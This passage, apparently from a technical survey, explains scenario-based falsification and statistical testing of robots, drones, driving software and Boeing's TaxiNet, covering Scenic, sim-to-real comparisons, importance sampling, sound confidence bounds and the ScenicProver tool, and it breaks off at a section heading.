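One way to get objects into stable poses is to let the simulator run for a second or two before the robot starts, then record where they come to rest. The resulting scenes no longer follow the program's distribution exactly, and an object may roll to a place that a requirement excludes, so the tester has to check the requirements again. Another way is to compute each object's stable resting positions in advance. A box, for example, can rest on any of its six faces. The sampler then picks a face, a point on the table and a yaw, which is much easier than searching over all six position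 and orientation values for a stable pose.

### A robot vacuum in a crowded room

Vin and colleagues used Scenic 3 to test the iRobot Create, a robot vacuum, in the simulator Webots. The vacuum had to clean more than a third of a room within five minutes. In signal temporal logic, this is

$$\Diamond_{[0,300]}\,(\text{coverage} > 1/3).$$

The cleaned share of the room never decreases, so the robustness value is that share after 300 seconds minus one third. A vacuum that has cleaned 40% of the room by then scores 0.07, and one that has cleaned 25% scores −0.08.

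Every run had a new room with four walls. The dining area had a table of random length and width, with three chairs tucked in around it and a fourth lying on its side. In the living area, a couch and a coffee table left gaps of random size, roughly as wide as the vacuum. Scenic then scattered small boxes, cylinders, cones and spheres as toys, and added a stack of three toy boxes as a taller obstacle. The vacuum started at a random place on the floor. Scenic's `mutate` statement also added noise to the furniture's positions and directions.

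The researchers tested the vacuum's default controller with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 toys, running 25 simulations for each number. The average robustness value fell clearly as the number of toys increased. With 16 toys, the vacuum failed in up to 44% of runs (11 of 25).

With only 25 runs, the true failure rate is uncertain. A standard 95% interval for 11 failures extends from about 27% to 63%. Even if the vacuum had never failed in one of the easier groups, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 13%. The decline across six groups is therefore better evidence than the percentage for any one of them. Part of the decline may occur because toys take up floor space that the vacuum cannot clean, which would lower the score if coverage refers to the whole floor.

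The experiment varied the scenario but did not compare search methods. The researchers chose the numbers of toys in advance, and Scenic drew the rooms at random without using the scores of earlier runs, so it is unknown whether an active sampler would have found more failures. With 16 toys, an active sampler could at most have roughly doubled the number of failures, because almost half of the runs already failed.

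### Drones, terrain and wind

The vacuum's surroundings changed only when it moved something, but a drone may face wind and changes in satellite reception during flight. These conditions add features unrelated to the positions of objects. A steady horizontal wind needs two numbers, speed and direction. If each gust has a starting time, duration, strength and direction, five gusts need 20 numbers. A tester can use fewer by giving all the gusts the same shape, but the search will miss failures that occur only with a different shape.

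Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) argue in *AutonomyLens* that Scenic and OpenSCENARIO mainly suit settings with clear rules, such as roads, and that conditions like wind and poor satellite signals are hard to express in existing scenario languages. The difficulty is partly a matter of degree, since a Scenic program can set global parameters such as the weather. But the programmer has to write any change during the flight as a behaviour or monitor, and the simulator interface has to support it.

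AutonomyLens is a design for a system in which language models help with each stage of the testing loop:

1. A developer describes a test, and a language model drafts a structured scenario. It contains the goal of the mission, the terrain and buildings, the wind, the quality of satellite positioning, other people and aircraft, and specific difficulties such as gusts or trees that block the view. The developer reviews the draft.
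2. A second component translates the scenario into commands for a particular simulator. Drone simulators have different interfaces, so developers currently have to do this again for each one.
3. The simulation produces a record that combines the drone's data with the state of its surroundings at each moment.
4. A language model examines the record, suggests an explanation for any failure and proposes new tests.

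In Agrawal and colleagues' example, a drone tracks a missing person in a forested canyon and loses them near dense foliage, just as the wind gusts and the satellite signal weakens. The system would then propose runs with stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of signal. This kind of search can change one condition at a time, which may help separate causes that occurred together. But it has no score to minimise, and it depends on the model's explanation being right. Agrawal and colleagues warn that language models may invent explanations or be overconfident, so they want every explanation to cite specific moments in the record.

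AutonomyLens is at an early stage, and the paper contains no test results. Its only estimate of benefits comes from initial interviews with practitioners, which suggested that automation with tools of this kind could reduce validation effort by 50% to 80%. Agrawal and colleagues list choosing the next test among the unsolved problems, because a developer has a limited budget and needs a rule for when to stop.

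Terrain is easier to include, since Scenic can load it as a mesh. *Scenic for ROS*, a conference presentation by Torfah, Kim and colleagues (2024), shows a robot that has to cross hills to reach a target. Scenic shifts the hills at random while the researchers vary the robot's width and height, so the scenario can help them choose a design that copes with many landscapes.

### Robot arms and household robots

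ROS is a widely used set of software for connecting the parts of a robot. Torfah and colleagues use it to connect Scenic to the simulator Gazebo, so that Scenic can send starting positions and actions and receive the state of the simulated world. *GzScenic* (2021), which presents an earlier tool for generating Gazebo scenes with Scenic, notes that Scenic could not arrange objects in three dimensions at the time.

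One test in the presentation required Toyota's Human Support Robot to fetch a bottle of water from a corridor where the arrangement of chairs varied. The search found that the robot sometimes failed to avoid chairs when moving backwards, and that it had difficulty planning a path.

Another test used a Franka Emika Panda robot arm in Webots. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and its controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in scenes from Scenic. The hardest targets were just beyond the obstacle.

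This failure depends on the position of the target relative to the obstacle, and VerifAI's cross-entropy and bandit samplers can miss this kind of combination. A scenario author can avoid the problem by placing the target relative to the obstacle, with the distance between them as an external parameter. Most of these failures are then in one or two buckets of a single feature.

Indoor scenes with several moving agents lead to different kinds of failure. Torfah and colleagues describe a scenario in Meta's simulator Habitat in which Spot, a four-legged robot, picks up a box from a bed while a person reaches for the same area. Spot then has to carry the box to the person in the living room without hitting a second robot that walks back and forth. In some runs, Spot never went to the living room because its navigation software could not find a path. Those runs would satisfy a specification that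 only forbids collisions, so the specification also needs to require that Spot deliver the box.

The presentation gives no failure rates for these robots. Its only before-and-after figures are for TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline. The aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of that line. After the researchers retrained the network on a new image set of the same size as the original, the violation rate fell from 45% to 17%, and the share of cases in which the aircraft left the runway fell from 9% to 0.6%.

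Work on robot arms has continued in RoboSuite, a simulator for tasks in which robots handle objects. *Scenic-RoboSuite Integration* (Sahil, 2025) describes a prototype that connects it to Scenic. Scenic needs meshes to check for collisions before the simulation exists, but RoboSuite builds its objects from XML files, which may describe a table as a box for the top and four cylinders for the legs. The prototype therefore builds a temporary RoboSuite environment, extracts the shape of each object, passes the shapes to Scenic and then builds the environment again for the actual run. Sahil lists this extraction among the parts that still need to be faster.

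In Sahil's example, an arm picks up a cube from a random place on a table. As printed, the program draws each horizontal coordinate with `Uniform(-0.2, 0.2)` instead of `Range(-0.2, 0.2)`, so each can only be -0.2 or 0.2. The cube could therefore start in only four places, and a search could cover them all in four runs. Sahil says the prototype runs single-arm scenarios reliably but some other features work only intermittently. He reports no failure rates.

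Benchmarks for robot arms have also become larger. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark from NVIDIA for robots meant to handle many different tasks, has 120 tasks at three levels of difficulty and a procedure for generating new scenes and tasks. The researchers also vary the conditions in a controlled way to see how sensitive each robot's behaviour is to them. Current systems performed poorly. The benchmark measures how often a robot succeeds on a fixed list of tasks, whereas a falsifier looks for the conditions in which it fails and could use these controlled changes as its feature space.

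## Whether simulated failures occur in the real world

The counterexamples described so far are all simulated runs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead a tester: false alarms, which are failures the real system would not have, and false confidence, in which the simulator hides failures the real system does have. Research done only in simulation usually leaves open whether its results hold in the real world. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark in CARLA, does not claim that its results transfer directly to cars on the road.

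The most direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real vehicle. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did this with a car on a test track.

### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

The car was a Lincoln MKZ with a lidar, three cameras and Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. The researchers drove it at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They had already recorded the site with lidar and cameras and built a digital twin, a virtual copy of its streets, in the driving simulator LGSVL.

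In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops for a moment and walks on. The tests vary the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 s), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 m) and the length of the stop (1 to 3 s). The safety rule requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper and 0.95 m from its sides.

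VerifAI sampled 1,294 tests from the Scenic program's fixed distribution, and about 2% broke the rule. The team plotted the scores and chose seven tests by eye: two failures, three passes with failures nearby in the feature space, and two passes surrounded by other passes. It left out another group of simulated failures, which had long delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

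On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The platform could not start automatically when the car came within a set distance, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to do about 25 runs.

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Track runs | Runs that broke the rule | Smallest distance in each track run |
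|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| Marginal pass 1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 m |
| Marginal pass 2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| Marginal pass 3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 m |
| Clear pass 1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 m |
| Clear pass 2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 m |

The car broke the rule in five of the eight track runs (62.5%) that repeated simulated failures, and it hit the dummy in one of those five. It followed the rule in 14 of the 15 runs (93.3%) that repeated simulated passes. The paper describes these percentages as shares of test cases, but they are shares of runs. Each of the two simulated failures occurred on the track at least once.

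If the simulator and track results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The strength of the connection is much less certain, because a standard 95% interval for five out of eight extends from 24% to 91%. The 93.3% also depends on which passes the team chose to repeat, so it does not measure how many real failures the simulator missed across the whole feature space.

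The distance rule was crude. The smallest distance in the collision run was 2.06 m, while another run reached 1.58 m without contact, presumably because the dummy was beside the car rather than in front of it. The team planned to measure the distance between surfaces instead.

### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

In the third marginal test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but on its first track run the real car came within 1.94 m. Fremont and colleagues list four possible sources of such differences:

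- The car may start from a slightly different place because of GPS error.
- The simulator's physics may be incomplete, or the dummy may start at the wrong moment.
- Simulated lidar and camera data differ from real data. For example, the simulated lidar may return fewer points.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which can change its timing.

To remove the error caused by starting the dummy by hand, the team re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual delays and distances from the recordings. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start from the real car's position in the simulator, so the researchers moved the simulated car slightly.

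They measured the remaining difference with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two trajectories in space or time. Two trajectories that match except for a 1 m difference at one point have a distance of 1, as do two identical trajectories that are 1 s apart. The average distance was between 5 and 11 for a track run and its simulations, and between 1.1 and 3.7 among the five simulations of the same run.

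If engineers could prove a limit on this distance, any simulated run that satisfied the rule by more than that limit would also be safe in reality. The largest margin among the seven tests was 3.45 m, less than any of the measured distances between simulation and track, so none of the simulated passes could guarantee a safe run.

Repeated simulations of the same test varied. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A test can therefore pass in one simulated run and fail in the next. Simulating each candidate several times before choosing track tests would show which results are stable.

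The researchers also replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In the fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They attributed the sixth, a collision, to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The analysis covers only the track runs, so it doesn't establish that the simulated failures had the same causes. A system can break the same rule in simulation and on the track for different reasons, and a repair based on the simulated failure might then leave the real fault in place.

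### Explaining an aircraft's failures in simulation

Finding the cause of a failure is easier in a simulator, where an engineer can change one condition and leave everything else alone. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. TaxiNet's neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's angle and its distance from the centreline, and a hand-written controller steers. Boeing initially withheld information about the training images, so the Berkeley researchers did not know what gaps they might have.

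The Scenic program varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, so the rule gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and then required it to stay there:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(e \le 1.5),$$

where $e$ is the distance from the centreline in metres. In more than 4,000 random runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, TaxiNet satisfied this rule only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway.

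The researchers then plotted the scores against each feature. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off about 1,350 to 1,500 m down the runway, where a crossing runway hides the markings. Its poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain, since it did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. The aircraft's own shadow appeared in the images shortly after noon and was much fainter under clouds. When the researchers repeated the runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

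When the counterexamples were rerun with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft satisfied the rule every time, so the failures came from the network, not the controller.

Next, they trained new versions of the network on images generated from Scenic programs, using the same number of images as before.

| Training images | Runs that satisfied the rule | Runs that left the runway |
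|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes from the same program, chosen with a Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The new networks no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds. The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. It also did worse than the other two new versions on the rest of the runway.

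Adding failure cases to the training set was less successful. The researchers enlarged the random set by 20% and continued training. When the added scenes were random, the share of runs that satisfied the rule rose from 82% to 85%. It stayed at 82% when the scenes came from a cross-entropy search for failures, and fell to 73% when they were images of the crossing alone. Counterexamples can therefore reveal a weakness without being good training data for correcting it.

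All of these tests used X-Plane, as did the new training images. The study therefore supports its explanations of TaxiNet's simulated failures but does not test whether a real aircraft would fail in the same conditions. Fremont and colleagues argue that shadows and runway crossings could easily cause trouble in the real world, which is plausible. But a real shadow may look different enough from a simulated one that the network handles it better or worse.

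### Searching recorded drives for a simulated failure

Checking a simulated failure against recorded data costs less than testing on a track or with a real aircraft. If a search finds that a car fails when it approaches a stationary vehicle and changes lane, an engineer can look for recordings of real drives that include this situation and run the car's software on the images. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) describes how to search recorded data for single moments that match a scenario. Kim and colleagues extended the method to events over time, using the definition of a match described earlier. Their algorithm takes a Scenic program, a labelled recording and a minimum duration of $m$ time steps.

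1. It translates each behaviour in the program into a state machine, whose states are manoeuvres such as "follow lane" and "change lane". The program's conditions determine when the machine can move from one state to another.
2. A constraint solver assigns each object in the program to a recorded object of the same type that is visible for at least $m$ steps.
3. The algorithm slides a window of $m$ steps along the recording. It skips any window whose first moment is not a possible starting scene.
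4. Within the window, it keeps track of every state each machine could be in and drops those that contradict the recorded manoeuvre. If an object has no states left, the window does not match.
5. If no window matches, the solver tries another assignment of objects until none remain.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the lane-change example described earlier, in which the random threshold lies between 1 and 15 m. The recording shows one parked car and one moving car. The algorithm first assigns the ego to the parked car, which fails because the program never lets the ego stand still. It then assigns the ego to the moving car. At a distance of 20 m, the ego can only be following its lane. At 14 m, it could be following its lane or changing lane, depending on the threshold, so the algorithm keeps both possibilities. The recorded car then changes lane at 10 m, which the program allows,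 so the recording matches.

Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer for the labels it receives, assuming that the translation into state machines is correct. They tested it on four scenarios, each with five videos from nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives. They also gave the images and the same questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two general-purpose models that can interpret video.

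| Method | Correct answers (of 20) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Scenic query | 16 | 0.06 s |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 41 s |
| Claude 3.5 | 9 | 6.3 s |

The comparison favours the query, because it received labels for every object's position and manoeuvre, while the models had to work these out from the images. The models also had to identify the right objects for an answer to count. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The query's four errors came from the labels. In one video, the labelling software switched a car's label between left turn and right turn while the car was turning left.

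Search time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects in the program. With eight cars in both the program and the recording, there are 40,320 possible assignments, and the search exceeded its 10-second limit. Busy streets increase the number of assignments further, since four cars in a program can be matched to 30 recorded cars in 657,720 ways.

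The experiments measured only how well the algorithm finds matching drives. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a failure found in a simulator persisted on real images. If the algorithm found no matching drives, that result would also be hard to interpret, because falsification tends to find situations that are rare in recorded data. A recording also does not change in response to the software under test, so it can show whether a network fails to detect a pedestrian, but not whether the car would have stopped in time if the network had detected the pedestrian a second later.

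### Images, physics and other road users

A simulated car can behave differently from a real one because its sensors receive different data, its body moves differently, or other road users act differently. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separates the first two causes using a small robot car on indoor tracks. It compares four set-ups: full simulation, a real car that receives simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual obstacles added to its real sensor data (mixed reality), and an entirely real test.

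The tests covered two driving systems. One is a neural network trained on real camera images that turns each image directly into driving commands. The other detects obstacles with lidar and then plans a path around them. The table shows how often each system hit an obstacle or left the road.

| Test | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
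| Lidar system, same obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation produced false alarms for the camera system on the first track and missed its failures in the unfamiliar room. It also missed every failure of the lidar system. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true obstacle positions in a separate test, it succeeded in all eight real runs. Its real failures therefore came from perception, which worked too well in the simulator.

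On a structural similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulated obstacle images scored 0.21 against the real ones and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. A camera network trained on real images may fail in simulation only because the images look unfamiliar.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same steering commands, its turning radius was 45% too small in left turns and 14% too small in right turns, perhaps because the developers had calibrated the simulator on right turns. Its braking distance was about 12% too short. When the real car received simulated sensor data, the errors in turning radius disappeared, largely because the same car was moving in these runs and in the real-world tests. Its braking distance was about 5 cm too long, a larger error than in full simulation. The camera system still failed all five runs in that set-up, so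 using a real car did not correct the false alarms.

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the small car, simple tracks and unrealistic graphics may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but of a different magnitude. The study also had few runs and used only stationary obstacles.

This experiment therefore leaves out other road users, and the track study largely did too. The dummy at GoMentum moved as the simulated pedestrian did, in a straight line at 1 m/s with one stop. The comparison tested how Apollo reacted to that pedestrian, but not whether real pedestrians behave that way. A failure can recur on a track and still depend on unrealistic behaviour, like that of the pedestrians who walked into stationary cars in adaptive stress testing.

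The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving. Of these, 84 deal mainly with perception, 51 with how scenarios represent the world, 21 with the car's physical response and 15 with the behaviour of road users. None focused mainly on the car's estimate of its own position, although GPS error was one of the suspected causes of disagreement at GoMentum.

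### Simulators built from recorded drives

Some simulators now reduce the gap by starting from real drives. In the survey, 12 studies reconstruct scenes or traffic from driving recordings, and six use neural rendering. Neural rendering software learns a three-dimensional representation of a street from recorded images and computes what a camera would see from a new position. The images can look much more realistic than those from a conventional simulator, but they can contain errors, such as objects that were never there. Neural rendering also doesn't correct errors in the simulated physics of the car.

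Recorded traffic also becomes unreliable as soon as the ego departs from the original drive. Suppose a car followed the recording vehicle at 10 m, and the software under test brakes earlier than the original driver did. If the simulator simply replays the other car's movement, that car will hit the ego, and the monitor will record a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. To prevent this, some researchers train traffic models on driving logs so that the other cars react. Bergamini and colleagues, whom the survey cites, built such a simulator. But these models learn mostly from ordinary driving, and a falsifier pushes them into situations that their training data rarely contain.

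It is still difficult to connect better realism with better test results. Only 61 of the 235 studies report measurements from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. If a study measures only how realistic its images are, a tester cannot tell whether the same counterexamples would appear on the road. To find out, researchers need paired runs like those at GoMentum, with the same test repeated several times in simulation and in the real world.

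## What a search says about how often a system fails

In Chang and colleagues' platoon scenario, one search of 1,000 samples found 528 counterexamples and another of the same size found 104. Neither number is a failure rate, because each search steered its tests towards conditions in which the cars fail.

A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Suppose a guided search settles on a point where two cars come within 5.3 m of each other, just short of violating a 5 m minimum, and tries 2,000 small variations of it. If all of them pass, the tester has learned almost nothing about the rest of the feature space. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that even when falsifiers based on optimisation or reinforcement learning find failures, they usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

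### What 2,000 clean runs show

Independent random draws do allow a bound. RAND's formula for road miles works for simulated runs too. If each run fails with probability $p$, setting the chance of 2,000 clean runs, $(1-p)^{2000}$, to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.0015.$$

If the true failure rate were above 0.15%, fewer than 1 in 20 batches of 2,000 runs would have no failures. A tester who sees no failures in 2,000 runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.15%. For $n$ runs without a failure, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$.

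The same reasoning works when some runs fail. The Clopper–Pearson method sets the upper bound at the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. One failure in 2,000 runs gives a bound of 0.24%, and three give 0.39%.

The bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution that the scenario program defines. It still holds under rejection sampling, because the accepted scenes are independent draws from that distribution. VerifAI's default for external parameters is a Halton sequence, whose points are not random, so a tester who wants a bound has to switch to random sampling.

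A rate of 0.15% per run may also be far too high. If a car meets the situation once a day, it could fail about once every two years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars could fail more than once a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds per run, one simulator would need almost three years.

### Weighting the runs of a guided search

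An active sampler invalidates the bound because its draws no longer follow the program's distribution and each draw depends on earlier results. Importance sampling corrects for the change in distribution by weighting each failure, but it doesn't correct for the dependence between draws.

In the earlier cross-entropy search over trigger distances, ten failures have shifted most of the probability to the 14 to 16 m bucket. The tester now stops updating the sampler and draws 1,000 new runs from this distribution.

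| Trigger distance | Probability per bucket in the program | Probability per bucket in the search | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 m | 0.20 | 0.72 | 720 | 72 | 0.28 | 20.0 |
| Other four buckets | 0.20 | 0.07 | 280 | 3 | 2.86 | 8.6 |

The raw count gives a failure rate of 7.5%. The weight is the program's probability divided by the search's probability, so a failure in the over-tested bucket counts for about a quarter of a failure. The weighted total is 28.6 failures in 1,000 runs, or 2.9%. In general, if $p$ is the program's distribution and $q$ the one the search draws from, the estimate is

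$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

This works only if $q$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible and the tester knows $q$ for every run. Bayesian optimisation calculates its next point instead of drawing it at random, so its runs have no usable weights.

A poor choice of $q$ can make the estimate less accurate than plain random sampling. In the example, one more failure in the 14 to 16 m bucket would raise the estimate by 0.03 percentage points, but one more elsewhere would raise it by 0.29. Corso and colleagues advise checking for samples with such large weights and describe remedies such as limiting the weights or combining the result with an estimate from plain random sampling. Nobody can compute the ideal $q$, because its formula contains the failure rate the tester is trying to estimate.

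A good $q$ greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Plain sampling needs about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 1,000 to within 1% of its value, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019).

Searches for a single failure tend to produce a poor $q$ because they concentrate on one way of failing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that efficient estimation often needs a distribution with several peaks. Long runs are also difficult because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per time step. If $p$ is 1.2 times $q$ at each of 50 steps, the run's weight is about 9,100. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this by letting $q$ depend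 on the current state of the simulation. On four test systems, its estimates were more accurate than those of plain sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

Multilevel splitting avoids an explicit $q$ by breaking a rare event into less rare stages. Suppose a tester wants the probability that two cars come within 5 m of each other. Of 1,000 random runs, 100 bring them within 12 m. The tester copies these 100 and changes the copies slightly at random until there are 1,000 varied runs that all bring the cars within 12 m. If 100 of those come within 8 m, and 100 of the next 1,000, made the same way, come within 5 m, the estimate is $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000. This estimate uses 100 failures, whereas 3,000 plain random runs would contain about three. The random changes need extra simulations, and the method works only if the score, here the distance between the cars, falls gradually towards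 a failure.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses random simulations to estimate how likely a system is to satisfy a formal requirement, with a statistical guarantee on the estimate's error. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as it claims, whatever that value is. The intervals from a sound 95% method therefore miss the true value at most 5% of the time.

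The confidence interval in most statistics textbooks is not sound. It extends $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ to either side of the observed failure rate $\hat{p}$. After 2,000 runs without a failure, $\hat{p}$ is zero, so the interval has no width, and a tester who relied on it would conclude that the system never fails.

Sound methods differ in how many runs they need. To estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the widely used Okamoto bound needs 18,445 runs, while Clopper–Pearson, which Budde and colleagues recommend, needs at most 9,701. In their survey of existing tools, five of eight used a sound method by default for a fixed number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user set the precision and the tool decided how many runs to make.

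Many of the unsound tools check the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Repeating a test until it passes is a simpler version of this mistake. To claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs a batch of 299 runs with no failures. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1%, and after each batch with a failure the tester starts a new one without fixing anything. Each batch has a 5% chance of being clean, so the tester has a 64% chance of getting a clean batch within 20 tries and wrongly claiming a rate below 1%.

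Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found related errors in the correctness proofs of most earlier work on statistical model checking of systems with unknown transition probabilities. They show that a tester who keeps checking ordinary confidence intervals will eventually see one that excludes the true value. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. The tester can then check the result after every run and stop at any point. Together with other improvements, this reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous best tool.

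### How ScenicProver combines tests and proofs

A bound from testing a whole system becomes invalid whenever the software changes, and it doesn't use what engineers already know, such as a sensor's guaranteed accuracy. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built on Scenic that addresses both problems. Its running example is an automatic emergency brake that estimates the distance to the car ahead by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera.

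1. **Components.** The engineer divides the system into parts with declared inputs and outputs: perception, control and the vehicle's brakes. A component can be readable code or a black box.
2. **Contracts.** Each component gets an assumption and a guarantee. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Perception must estimate the distance to within 0.1 m, control must brake fully when the estimate falls below a danger threshold, and full braking must reduce the speed by 0.9 m/s per time step until the car stops.
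3. **Evidence.** ScenicProver accepts three kinds. It can simulate a fixed number of random runs and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound. It can check a formal proof in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, in which case the contract holds with probability 1. Or the user can state an assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee, with a probability and a confidence.
4. **Combination.** If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their failure rates. The confidence levels multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent.
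5. **Conclusion.** A further proof shows that the combined contracts imply the requirement on the whole car, here that it always stays more than 5 m behind the car ahead. ScenicProver then prints the argument as a tree, with the evidence for each step.

ScenicProver avoids some simulations through an operation that Vin and colleagues call a weak merge. The radar's guarantee holds if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's holds in clear weather. When both sensors are accurate, the median is too, because it equals one of their readings or lies between them. Proof therefore supports one contract for clear weather and cars at least that wide, testing supports another for all other conditions, and the weak merge combines them into a contract that covers all conditions. The starting scene fixes the weather and car width, so ScenicProver can check whether the proof covers a scene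 and, if it does, skip the simulation.

### The braking and drone studies

Vin and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that had the same eight hours of simulation but no sensor guarantees. In the second study, a drone must fly along a wall in wind, staying more than 1 m from the wall and the floor and moving closer whenever it is too far away. The sensor guarantees in this study cover good satellite reception and light wind.

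| | Braking, baseline | Braking, ScenicProver | Drone, baseline | Drone, ScenicProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Runs covered by proof | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound on success | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For the drone, about 53% of scenes fell within the rated conditions, so the same simulation time counted for about twice as many runs, and the bound on the failure rate dropped from 0.39% to 0.19%.

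The braking comparison is less clear. Its baseline tests whether perception is accurate, not whether the car keeps its distance. An estimate that is 20 cm off counts as a failure even if the car stops in time, so a direct test of the 5 m rule might have given a higher bound than either column. The brakes also have an assumed success rate of 99%, which lowers the bound in both columns by one percentage point and keeps the combined bound from exceeding 99%, however much perception is tested.

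The failure counts are also inconsistent with the sensor guarantees. ScenicProver tested only the conditions without guarantees, and 5.4% of those runs failed. If the other conditions were free of failures, the baseline should have had about 128 failures, but it had 220, a difference too large to be chance. The simulated sensors may have sometimes missed their guaranteed accuracy even in conditions the guarantees covered. If so, the combined argument assumed that some failures the simulator produced could not happen. Vin and colleagues do not discuss this. Most of the three-point gain comes from the higher share of successful runs, and only about half a point from the larger number of runs.

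Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks every proof, so Lean would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Vin and colleagues note that their bounds hold for the simulated system, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

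### Estimating long drives from short ones

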